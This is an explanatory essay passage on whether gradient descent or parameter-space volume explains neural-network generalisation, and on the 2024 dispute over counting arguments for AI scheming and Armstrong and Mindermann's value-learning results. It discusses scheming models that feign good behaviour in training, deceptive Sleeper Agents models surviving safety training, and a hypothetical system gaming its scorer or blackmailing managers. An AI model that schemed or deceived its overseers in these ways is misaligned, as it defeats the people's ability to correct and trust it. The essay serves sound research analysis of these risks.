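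The two methods gave similar results. SGD misclassified an average of 1.88% of the test images, and the Bayesian samples 1.61%. The 913 functions that both methods found accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. A few dozen functions made up 90% of each set, and the two methods typically gave these functions probabilities within a factor of ten of each other. If gradient descent had supplied most of the bias, a different few dozen functions would have dominated the trained networks, or the Bayesian samples would have made many more mistakes.

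The researchers also found strong correlations when they used images of clothing, film reviews and a small set of ionosphere measurements, and when they used four variants of SGD. The match got closer as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 digits.

The agreement between trained networks and Bayesian samples got much worse when 20% of the training images had random labels. The trained networks then had an average error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian samples. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Training had found most of the functions with high posterior probability, but also a great many others.

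Mingard and colleagues suggest an explanation for both results. When one function occupies a region of weights many orders of magnitude larger than competing functions do, gradient descent is likely to end up there, almost regardless of its own biases. Random labels spread the posterior more evenly across functions, so the details of training have more influence. If this is right, the match depends on the data as well as the network, and we shouldn't expect it on every task.

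### Training without gradients

Other researchers have used guess and check directly, which avoids the approximation but works only with very little data. If a coin toss decided each label in a training set of 32, all the labels would be correct about once in 4.3 billion tries.

Chiang et al. (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, reported that guess and check, which draws random weights until they fit the training data, reaches test accuracy comparable to SGD when there are few training examples. They used 2 to 32 training images from two classes and a network with more than 10,000 weights, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. The same network could also fit its training images perfectly while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that weight settings that generalise well occupy much more space than those that fit the training data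 but generalise badly.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues compared only networks with similar training loss, as they explain in their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*. Loss is a measure of error that can keep falling after a network gets every training label right, as the network becomes more confident. Without this restriction, they say, SGD would do much better than guess and check, because guess and check mostly finds networks with higher loss. But finding lower loss may be part of what gradient descent contributes, and if so, the restriction removes some of the effect being tested.

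Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found another problem when they repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, producing 2,000 networks with each method. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check's accuracy hardly changed.

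Large starting weights make the network very confident as soon as its labels are right. The loss is then low, so the gradients are tiny and training practically stops. Guess and check doesn't have this problem because, in the networks tested, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which class the network chooses.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. If gradient descent did nothing more than fit the data, SGD should have stayed near 83% with either set of starting weights, and the further training shouldn't have helped. Its results look more like the last column of the table, where training favours a good function that random sampling rarely finds.

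Much of the accuracy still seems to come from the architecture. Random networks that happened to fit 16 images reached about 83% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing between two equally common digits. Peleg and Hein also separated the effects of width and depth. Widening the networks improved SGD but mostly didn't improve guess and check, so they attribute this gain to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse and SGD either worse or no better, which they attribute to the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful with more data.

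### What does it mean for the optimiser to matter?

Some of this dispute is verbal. Mingard and colleagues say that SGD isn't the primary source of inductive bias. In one of their experiments with Adam, a variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the average error from 1.13% to 2.67%. One person could say that the optimiser hardly matters because both figures are far below the 50% expected from guessing, while another could say that it matters a great deal because changing a single setting more than doubled the errors. If they both accept the figures, they may only be using "matters" differently. Mingard and colleagues make a similar distinction between asking why large networks generalise at all and asking how to make them generalise better.

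"Volume hypothesis" also has several meanings. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use it for the claim that, among weight settings with no training errors, those that generalise well take up a large volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use it for the claim that, apart from the loss, the volumes of different regions of weight space are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces. The first claim could be true even if gradient descent found networks that generalise well for some reason unrelated to volume.

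Without either expression, we can still ask whether SGD and guess-and-check would find the same functions from the same data. Peleg and Hein's 13-point gap is evidence that they don't with 16 images, but Mingard and colleagues' counts suggest that they nearly do with 10,000.

### Does the gap close with more data?

Pakman and colleagues tried to explain these conflicting results by testing training sets of intermediate size. They used 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of digits or clothing. Their three networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. A network with N such weights has 2ᴺ possible settings, so "volume" here is a count of settings.

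Nobody could check all of these settings, so the researchers estimated the count with a method from statistical physics. A program changes a few weights at a time and keeps a penalty for each combination of training and test accuracy. Every visit to a combination increases its penalty, which steers the search towards combinations it has rarely visited. Once the search visits all combinations about equally often, the penalties can be used to estimate how many settings produce each one.

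The accuracy advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. If gradient descent's own biases had mattered just as much with more data, the advantage should have persisted. The result fits the closer match that Mingard and colleagues found with larger training sets, but it is weaker evidence because it compares accuracy, not the particular functions learned. More data may bring two methods closer in accuracy simply by ruling out more bad functions. Six hundred images is also still a small training set, and the weights in most networks can take many more than two values.

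Theoretical results are mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a learner multiplies weight matrices to reconstruct a hidden matrix from a limited number of measurements. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent can still do well in such cases, as known results show, so it must be contributing something there. But the paper also proves that in a linear version of the problem, guess and check becomes perfect as the number of matrices grows.

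Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a more favourable result for random sampling in a common type of network. Suppose that a small network with width w and depth d would explain the data, but we use a larger one with width W and depth D. They prove that random weights that fit n examples will probably have an error rate of at most roughly

w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the top line is 300,000, although the larger network has about nine million weights. The reason is that a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, so the settings that copy the small network vastly outnumber those that fit the data and generalise badly.

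This doesn't contradict Alexander and colleagues' result about width, because Madhow and Wang's guarantee also weakens as W grows if n stays the same. It shows that a network could generalise without help from the optimiser, but not what gradient descent finds, so the optimiser might still improve or worsen generalisation.

### Do random networks favour simple functions?

These results would be easier to understand if random weights tended to produce simple functions. Researchers often test this with Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Seven such inputs have only 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 digits can list a function's output for every combination. A function that always outputs 0 gives a string of 128 zeros, which is easy to compress, unlike most strings. Experimenters can therefore compare a function's complexity with how often random networks compute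 it, without defining functions by a sample of test images. This is practical with small networks because experimenters can sample millions of them.

A function's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can calculate this exactly in general, so researchers use substitutes such as compressed length. In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) reports that a function's prior probability is at most about 2^(−aK), where a depends on the network. When a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves this limit.

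The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, which counteracts this preference for simplicity. If probabilities are close to the limit and a = 1, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If a = 0.9, functions with K = 120 together get about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the probability of those with K = 20. A random network is then very likely to compute a complex function, even though any particular simple function is still more probable than any particular complex one.

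Mingard reports that increasing the spread of a network's starting weights can push it into such a regime, which researchers call chaotic, where it generalises poorly. The thesis draws partly on *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which he published with three co-authors in Nature Communications in 2025. Pakman and colleagues describe the same finding from that paper, that weakening the preference for simplicity harms generalisation.

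According to the thesis, these predictions also hold for networks trained with standard optimisers. This is useful evidence against the rival view, because if gradient descent alone produced the preference for simplicity, trained networks should have generalised well even when the random ones were complex. The evidence isn't conclusive, because changing the starting weights may also change how gradient descent behaves, as it did in Peleg and Hein's experiment.

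Gradient training can also strengthen the preference for simple functions. Mingard found that in a simplified network for Boolean functions, weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small, strengthened this preference and improved generalisation. The preference only helps if the function to be learned is simple. Pakman and colleagues therefore argue that simplicity explains more than volume does. Whether a region of weights "generalises well" depends on the test data, but we can describe a network's preference for simple functions without mentioning any test.

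### Language models and reinforcement learning

Scherlis and Belrose come closest to testing any of this on a language model. They estimated that randomly drawn weights have about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of behaving almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights.

The researchers started from the trained weights, moved in random directions, and measured how far they could go before the model's predictions changed by more than a set amount. From these distances they estimated the volume of the surrounding region. A simple version of this method underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude because it almost always misses the flattest directions, in which the weights can move furthest. They used information from the optimiser to sample those directions more often, but the estimate could still be far too low.

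Such a tiny probability isn't evidence that training departs from the Bayesian posterior. In the table, function A had a prior of 0.008, but its posterior was 80% because the alternatives were even less probable. To test whether training matches the posterior for a language model, researchers would have to compare the model with others that fit the text equally well and measure how often training produces each one. Nobody can train a large model a million times to do this.

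Scherlis and Belrose report that networks that fit their training data but generalise badly occupy smaller regions than networks that generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports the same for networks deliberately made to generalise badly, but accepts that gradient descent also has other biases. We would expect these findings if volume guides training, but they don't show that it does, because networks that generalise well could occupy larger regions even if gradient descent found them for other reasons.

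Scherlis and Belrose think that training real networks probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. They defend a weaker claim, that training reaches different regions in proportion to their size, even if it doesn't sample evenly within each region.

Feature learning, in which a network's inner layers change to represent the data in new ways, is another reason to doubt that the close match on MNIST extends to large language models. Mingard's thesis finds that SGD approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when feature learning occurs. The formula for infinitely wide networks leaves feature learning out. Language models probably depend heavily on it, so their starting weights may be much less useful for predicting what they will learn.

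None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes those that earn reward more likely. The comparison would be harder to define there, because the system's actions affect which data it sees next, so there is no training set to hold constant while sampling random weights. Researchers could still compare optimisers, or retrain small systems many times and count the strategies that result. Until they do, the results on digits and Boolean functions are weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning would favour an honest system or a scheming one.

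## Was the dispute over counting arguments for scheming verbal?

Nobody has measured how often reinforcement learning would produce a scheming system. Some researchers have instead used counting arguments to argue that training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible models are schemers than are not. These arguments led to a long online dispute in 2024, in which the two sides were often counting different things.

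### Carlsmith's two arguments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the argument in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. Suppose training rewards a model for helping users. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, such as helping users or getting the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. If it wants the world to contain as many stamps as possible in ten years, for example, it has a reason to help users now, because otherwise training might change its goal. So there seem to be more schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, and, other things being equal, we should expect gradient descent to find a schemer.

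Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He doesn't rely on it, because gradient descent might favour one kind of model over the other. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still earn high reward, so we should take scheming seriously unless somebody can explain why training would avoid them. He admits that this argument is "not especially principled".

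Both versions assume that the model has goals, understands its own training, and would find scheming a good way to achieve those goals. Carlsmith has in mind models trained on long, varied tasks, and he doesn't claim that every language model is like this. His report also contains arguments about the route that training takes from one model to the next, which don't reduce to counting.

### Would the same argument rule out generalisation?

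Belrose and Pope (2024) give the best-known reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they construct a parallel argument with a false conclusion. A network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but a network that merely fits its training data could do anything elsewhere. On this argument, there are "more" networks that fail on new data, so gradient descent should find one of those, but trained networks usually generalise quite well.

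Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁸ possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function gives one of these answers, right or wrong, for every pair, so the number of possible functions is

19,999^100,000,000, or about 10^430,100,828

The training set contains 992 problems. Functions that get all of them right can still give any answer to the other 99,999,008, which leaves roughly 10^430,096,561 functions. A random one of these would, on average, get about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, or one in 19,999. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate the proportion that get more than half of the remaining problems right, but the number was too small for their software. Yet networks trained on these 992 problems do generalise to new ones.

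Researchers have deliberately trained some networks to generalise badly, which shows that networks can compute functions that generalise badly. Ordinary training must therefore be avoiding those functions.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally probable when we have no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. They mention a puzzle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If we treat all lengths as equally probable, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2. But a cube of that size has a volume of at most 1/8 of a cubic metre, so if we treat all volumes as equally probable, the probability is 1/8.

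Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope conclude that counting arguments give no reason to expect scheming, and they put the probability that it will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at 0.1% or less.

### Functions, parameter settings and programs

Several researchers replied in the comments under the essay. Evan Hubinger, who had presented a counting argument for scheming in an earlier talk, agreed that a count of functions "won't work". He said the counting arguments he liked had always been about parameterisations, the parameter settings that compute a function. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that Carlsmith explains the strict argument without endorsing it, and called the comparison with overfitting, where a model fits its training data in a way that fails on new data, "a strawman". Alex Turner, who had read a draft of the essay, said that the draft had blamed the mistake on counting functions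 instead of parameter settings, but that the published version left this out.

The claim that there are "more" schemers therefore has at least three meanings. It could mean that schemers make up the greater share of functions (more₁), of parameter settings (more₂), or of programs when short ones are given more weight (more₃).

These counts can give very different results. Suppose a small network has 1,000 parameter settings that fit its training data. Of these, 900 compute a single function that generalises, and the other 100 are shared among 99 functions that memorise the training data and fail elsewhere. The function that generalises is then 1% of the functions but accounts for 90% of the settings. Someone who says that most of the models memorise and someone who says that most of them generalise could both be right about this network.

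The program count also depends on how long a program each function requires. If the function that generalises takes 10 bits and each of the others takes 20, it gets about 91% of the count.

| What we count | What we treat as equally probable | Share of the function that generalises |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Each function | 1% |
| Parameter settings | Each setting | 90% |
| Programs, weighted by length | Each result of a series of coin flips | 91% |

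### Weighting programs with coin flips

The weighting by length follows from a simple procedure. In it, a computer that can run any program reads its program from a tape of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. We fill the tape by flipping a fair coin, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The computer stops reading as soon as it has a complete program, so no complete program can be the beginning of a longer one.

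The chance that the tape begins with a particular n-bit program is (1/2)ⁿ, because all n flips have to match the program. This is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-bit program and 1 in 1,048,576 for a 20-bit program.

We can also think of this as a count. The first 20 flips can come out in 1,048,576 equally probable ways. Only one of these is a given 20-bit program, but 1,024 begin with a given 10-bit program, since the last 10 flips can be anything. The computer never reads those last 10 bits, but we still count every way they could come out. In the example above, the function that generalises gets 1,024 of these results and the 99 others get one each, so its share is 1,024 out of 1,123, or about 91%. If the others needed only 15 bits each, the function that generalises would get 32 results for every one of theirs, and its share would fall to about 24%.

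A function's total probability is the sum of the weights of all the programs that compute it. The resulting distribution is the Solomonoff prior, one of the universal priors that worried Christiano.

Hubinger used this way of counting to explain what goes wrong in the addition example. Storing 992 answers separately takes about 14,000 bits, but a short program can add. Functions that memorise are far more numerous, but each needs such a long program that together they get very little of the probability. He concluded that counting arguments are valid, and correctly predict generalisation, if we count the right way.

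### Do short programs favour schemers?

Hubinger then argued that the same count could still favour scheming. He assumed that an honest model and a schemer need the same knowledge and planning ability, so they differ only in the part of the program that specifies the goal. For an honest model, that part must specify one particular goal in full, whereas for a schemer it only has to make the model care about something in the long run, which can be anything.

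Suppose that it takes 20 bits to specify an honest model, which has the intended goal. Specifying that a model is a schemer takes 15 bits, and specifying the schemer's goal takes another 10. Any particular schemer therefore takes 25 bits and is 1/32 as probable as the honest model. But there are 1,024 such schemers, so together they are 32 times as probable as the honest model.

The result depends heavily on the numbers, which are invented. If being a schemer took 22 bits instead of 15, the honest model would be four times as probable as all the schemers together. Hubinger accepted that people could contest this assumption. One commenter objected that he had allowed for only one goal that earns high reward without scheming, when there might be many, such as pleasing whoever scores the answers. If there were 64 such goals of 20 bits each, the non-schemers would be twice as probable as the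 schemers. Hubinger agreed that he had assumed only one such goal, and said he had chosen the simplest model that would make his point about counting.

The Solomonoff prior also doesn't account for how long a program takes to run. A speed prior gives less weight to slow programs, and this probably counts against schemers, which have to work out what their overseers want as well as how to achieve their own goals. In one simple version, a program that takes twice as long gets half the weight. If scheming doubled the running time, the schemers' lead of 32 to 1 would shrink to 16 to 1, and it would disappear if scheming took 32 times as long. Carlsmith thinks this "extra cognitive faff" matters more than the simplicity of a schemer's goals. Hubinger said he usually prefers priors that limit computation too, although he doubts they rule scheming out.

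### Which parts of the dispute were verbal?

Much of the original dispute disappears once the subscripts are in place. Belrose and Pope had shown that counting functions gives the wrong answer about generalisation, and Hubinger said he would never suggest counting them. So the two sides weren't disagreeing about functions when Belrose and Pope wrote that counting arguments are unsound and Hubinger replied that they are "totally valid".

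Two smaller disagreements were also verbal. In one, Belrose denied that the Solomonoff prior is a form of indifference, because it strongly favours short programs. Hubinger said that it is, because each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They agreed about the probability of every program and differed only over whether to call the prior "indifference". Belrose remarked that the question might become terminological.

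The other disagreement was about the phrase "counting argument". Belrose thought that the correct calculation would weight each parameter setting by how likely random initialization is to produce it. She didn't consider that a counting argument, since it doesn't assume that anything is equally probable. Hubinger called a calculation of this kind "exactly the sort of counting argument that I like". They had the same calculation in mind, so this disagreement was about what to call it, not about how networks behave.

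Hubinger also said that the essay's reasoning didn't correspond to any well-defined mathematical object, which seems mistaken. Turner answered that the set of functions that fit the training data is well defined, and Greenblatt agreed. In the addition example this set is finite, so we can give each function in it the same probability. The resulting distribution is a terrible guide to what networks learn, but Belrose and Pope's argument relied on that fact.

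After these exchanges, the main participants agreed on several things:

- Treating all functions as equally probable leads to the false prediction that networks only memorise.
- Many parameter settings can compute the same function, and any useful count has to allow for this.
- Nobody understands the space of parameter settings well enough to say what share of it belongs to schemers.
- Good evidence about what gradient descent favours would matter more than any of these counts.

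Hubinger and Turner both stated the third point in the comments. It means that nobody knows which numbers should replace the example's 900 and 100 for honest and scheming models. The experiments on parameter volume don't provide these numbers, because they tested whether small networks generalise, not whether they scheme.

### How far apart were they on scheming?

The two sides agreed about functions but still disagreed about how likely scheming was. One commenter put the probability of serious spontaneous scheming at about 25%, while Belrose and Pope put it at 0.1% or less.

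Even this gap could come partly from different meanings of "scheming". One reader took the 0.1% figure to mean that no AI system would ever do anything people might describe as scheming, and asked for a correction to the essay. Others pointed out that the figure covered only spontaneous scheming, since someone could obviously train a model to scheme. The reader admitted the mistake but still thought the claim was far too sweeping, because it covered all future AI systems. Two other commenters disagreed over whether a model that lies because training rewarded lying is a schemer. In Carlsmith's sense it isn't, unless it behaves well in training for the sake of some later goal.

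These differences explain only part of the dispute. If both sides stopped using the word "scheming" and asked how likely ordinary training is to produce a model that behaves well only so that it can pursue its own goals later, they would still give very different answers. Four disagreements remain, though not all of them are relevant to that probability.

### What did Hubinger's talk mean?

In his talk, Hubinger named three kinds of model after religious figures. A Christ has exactly the goals its makers want it to have, a Martin Luther looks up what they want, and a Blaise Pascal has other goals but behaves well to avoid punishment. He said there was essentially one Christ and a huge number of Pascals.

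Turner didn't see how this could have been a count of parameter settings. Infinitely many settings compute the same function, so saying that there is only one "doesn't make any sense with parameterizations". Hubinger answered that the talk was informal and gave the argument at a very high level. When someone asked him after the talk what he meant by "model space", he had said that he mostly meant either the space of weights or the space of functions over all inputs. This suggests that he hadn't always distinguished the two, and most listeners wouldn't have either.

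The disagreement is substantive, because there is some fact about what Hubinger meant, but settling it wouldn't help us learn what training produces. It still mattered to the critics, one of whom worried that people were making major life decisions based on arguments they had misunderstood. Turner complained that he had spoken to dozens of people about the essay's ideas and none had mentioned Hubinger's argument about programs. Hubinger conceded that he hadn't written up a careful version and said he was too busy with experiments to do so.

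### Is a uniform prior ever a fair default?

Belrose and Pope reject the principle of indifference altogether, so they reject the hazy argument along with the strict one. Carlsmith replied with an example in which Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all we know, Carlsmith thinks we should give a "hefty" probability to the restaurant being Chinese. Suppose we then learn that Bob spent another day playing golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have misled us about the golf, but Carlsmith doesn't think this is much evidence about the restaurant.

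In the same way, he thinks it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had tried training large networks. Learning that they generalise would count against scheming only if whatever makes gradient descent avoid overfitting also makes it avoid schemers. A schemer answers training questions correctly and can do the same with similar new ones, so it isn't an obvious case of overfitting. Hubinger went further and said that the absence of overfitting is the reason to worry, because scheming might be one of the simple strategies that training finds.

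Carlsmith is right that the failure of one count doesn't discredit all the others. But his restaurant example suits counting better than scheming does. A city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants because many people eat at them, so the number is evidence about where Bob went. The number of goals that a schemer could have isn't evidence that training often produces schemers. Goals also lack the natural units that restaurants have. We could treat wanting stamps as one goal, or as a thousand goals, each for different stamps.

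Carlsmith also asked his critics what they would put in place of the principle of indifference. In his example, one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, and we know nothing else. The probability that the murderer is Mortimer P. Snodgrass seems to be close to 1 in 1,000, and anyone who rejects the principle needs to explain why. Belrose said she planned to write about the principle separately.

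This disagreement is substantive, because the two sides would still recommend different probabilities to someone who knows nothing about gradient descent even if they stopped using the words "indifference" and "counting". No experiment could show directly which probability such a person ought to have, and "ought" here may be a bedrock concept, as it is in moral disputes. In practice, the question matters less as people learn more about training. Carlsmith said that he would happily focus less on counting if there were good evidence that gradient descent disfavours schemers.

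### Do networks behave like short programs?

Belrose objected that deep learning doesn't meaningfully resemble the Solomonoff prior. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time stay the same, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. She accepted for the sake of argument that the Solomonoff prior could lead to scheming, but took this as a reason not to use it as a model of real training.

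Hubinger agreed that the Solomonoff prior is badly wrong about networks in some respects. He used it because it is simple to reason about and predicts that learners will find simple patterns, as networks do. He also said more realistic versions usually lead him to the same conclusions. Belrose asked to see a version based on the Gaussian process that approximates wide random networks. Hubinger liked the idea but said it was hard to connect such low-level mathematics to something like deception.

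This dispute is substantive, and experiments could in principle settle it. In experiments, small random networks tend to compute simple functions, which gives Hubinger some support. But those experiments measured the simplicity of strings of 0s and 1s. They don't show whether a scheming model is simpler than an honest one in whatever sense matters for a large network, and the conclusion depends on that.

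Belrose and Pope offer some evidence for the opposite conclusion. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle clue that it is no longer in training. They add that modern networks behave like collections of shallower networks, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. A commenter replied that this may be true of a single pass through the network, but that systems built on language models already reason over many passes and can behave very differently after a small change to their instructions. The reply considerably weakens the argument for models that write out their reasoning before they act. It shows only that these features of networks may not prevent scheming, not that training favours schemers.

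### Do models have goals to count?

Counting goals is meaningful only if models have goals in a fairly strong sense. Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that a model's goal is a distinct internal part that drives its behaviour. If someone replaced that part, the model would apply all its skills to the new goal. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a model learns many habits for different situations and "goal" is our name for the pattern they make. They also argue that a replaceable goal would be inefficient, because the model would have to keep information useless for its current goal in case it was useful for another.

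Belrose and Pope illustrate the difference with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where frogs evolved, most of the dots were flies, so either description fits what the frog does. Belrose and Pope think the frog has no precise inner goal that would make one description the right one.

Carlsmith replied that people at least sometimes have goals in a stronger sense. He buys a flight to New York because he wants to be in New York, and he has in mind how the flight will get him there. If future models plan in this way, he sees no reason to deny that they have goals too.

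Part of the dispute is verbal, because the two sides could agree about everything a model does and what is inside it while disagreeing about whether to call the pattern a "goal". But even if they stopped using the word, they would still disagree about predictions. One commenter described a chess program that has never promoted a pawn to a knight, which is rarely a good move. If we think of the program as trying to win, we expect it to make this move as soon as doing so would win the game, but a list of its past habits alone gives us no reason to expect that.

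Belrose and Pope make a prediction about an imaginary hospital system. A language model proposes many plans for an operation, a second network scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. In a sense, the system contains the goal of avoiding lawsuits. But they expect that, with enough plans to choose from, it would pick strange ones that the second network mistakenly scores as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating theatre over and over and never operating. They don't expect it to invent clever ways of preventing lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers. Someone who thinks that powerful systems will pursue their inner goals in flexible ways should expect something different, at least from more capable systems, so this disagreement is substantive.

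In his own counting argument, Greenblatt imagines a model that makes many predictions and has a replaceable goal built out of them. To do well in training, the model has to predict many long-run outcomes, but it only needs to predict its reward once. A goal drawn at random from its predictions would therefore be more likely to concern some long-run outcome than its reward. This count is closer to how a network might work than a count of programs is, but it assumes that the model has a replaceable goal and understands its own training. Greenblatt called it a rough guess and said that it was reasonable to contest those assumptions.

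### Would deceptive models settle it?

Hubinger preferred experiments to any of these arguments and cited his own Sleeper Agents project, in which he and his colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively and then gave them standard safety training. The safety training removed the deception from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger said that this disproved the hypothesis that training naturally removes deceptive reasoning. A commenter objected that the researchers had put the deception there themselves, and that deception which arose by itself might be easier to remove. Hubinger conceded that "disprove" was perhaps too strong but still thought the evidence was good. The experiment provides evidence about whether scheming would survive training, but little evidence about how often training would produce it.

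Reports of deceptive behaviour in models from 2025 and 2026 have a similar limitation. They are evidence that trained networks can deceive people, but Belrose and Pope already accepted this and expected models to scheme if their training data contained enough scheming to imitate. A model may also lie to finish a task, or because training rewarded similar lies, without having any goal beyond the task.

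Even a clear case of scheming wouldn't show that the counting argument was right, since the model might have learned to scheme from stories about scheming machines. But if a model schemed when nobody had trained it to and its training data contained little scheming to imitate, a probability of 0.1% would become very hard to defend.

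## In value learning, are assumptions about human error just priors?

The dispute over counting arguments was partly about how to weight different models that fit the same training data. Value learning raises a similar problem about people, because different combinations of wants and mistakes can produce the same behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that a program can't choose between these combinations without "normative assumptions". A Bayesian might answer that these assumptions are just a prior.

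### Learning wants and errors together

Because someone who skips the gym may dislike exercise or may only have overslept, a program that learns values has to infer a pair. One half is a reward function, which scores acts by how much the person wants them. The other half is what Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a planner: whatever turns the person's wants into acts, including all their biases and slips. Bayes' rule gives

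P(pair | behaviour) ∝ P(pair) × P(behaviour | pair)

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

Most methods fix the planner in advance, usually by assuming that people choose what is best for them apart from random errors. Suppose a household robot watches Nell choose between tea and coffee and assumes she picks the drink she prefers nine times in ten. If it starts with even odds, seeing her choose tea once raises its probability that she prefers tea to 0.9, and seeing her choose it again raises it to about 0.99. If it assumed she picks the drink she prefers only one time in ten, the same two choices would make it about 99% sure that she prefers coffee.

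People also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a program that models all errors as random will infer a preference from a repeated mistake. Learning Nell's wants and errors together would be better, but her behaviour may not provide enough information.

Suppose Nell always chooses tea, and the robot considers three explanations.

| Explanation | Chance that she chooses tea | Prior | After 1 cup | After 1,000 cups |
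|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is rational and likes tea | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| She always errs and likes coffee | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| She acts by reflex and wants nothing | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For the first explanation, Bayes' rule gives 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.6, and every further cup gives the same result. Further draws brought Ruth and Omar closer together, but two robots with different priors about Nell would never converge, because tea is equally likely under all three explanations. One robot might always bring her tea while the other always brings her coffee.

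Asking Nell what she likes doesn't help, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says "I like tea", she could be rational and honest, or she could be making errors in both what she says and what she drinks.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. They assume that the program already has a full description of what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. Whatever the program then does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that it can't rule out.

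### Can simplicity pick out the right pair?

Results like this usually no longer apply once a learner prefers simple hypotheses. The argument that this one still applies has two parts, one better supported than the other.

The three explanations of Nell's tea extend to everything she does. She may be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what she does, slips included. She may always choose the worst option and hate everything she does. Or she may want nothing and follow a long list of rules. A programmer could write each explanation by adding a few lines to the shortest description of her behaviour, so all three are nearly as simple as the simplest possible pair.

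A reasonable account of Nell would have to be more detailed. For example, it might be that she likes tea, wants to sleep well, and underestimates how long caffeine keeps her awake. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any such account is considerably more complex than the three above. They point to anchoring, a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full account would have to include the size of the effect for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and one person's judgements can change with the order in which questions are asked.

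A critic replied online that this shows only that the reasonable account is complex. Nell's behaviour is complex too, and the reasonable account might still be the shortest way to produce it. In physics, the critic noted, someone could "explain" the history of the universe with a law that merely lists every event, but few people conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless there. Armstrong answered that a reasonable account must also generate a second complicated object, a record of how far each of Nell's choices falls short of what she wants. Unless there is a short way to derive that record from her behaviour, the account must be longer than a description of the behaviour alone. Nobody has found one, but that is weak evidence that none exists, so this part of the dispute is still open.

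The other part doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we reverse both halves of the reasonable pair, so that Nell wants the opposite of what we thought and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants, the two reversals cancel out and her behaviour stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. For example, "pick the drink with the lowest score" is about as long as "pick the drink with the highest score".

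Pairs that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ in probability, because under the coin-flip weighting a pair that is five bits shorter is 32 times as probable. But the proof doesn't establish which pair is shorter, and that may depend on the language. A simplicity prior could therefore favour Nell's real wants over their opposites, but perhaps only because of how somebody designed the language.

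If we only want to predict what Nell will do, the reversed pair can be fairly described as the original in different notation, and arguing over which is correct would be pointless. But the choice matters if we build a robot to maximise her reward function, because the robot would act very differently under the two pairs.

### What is left after banning "prior"?

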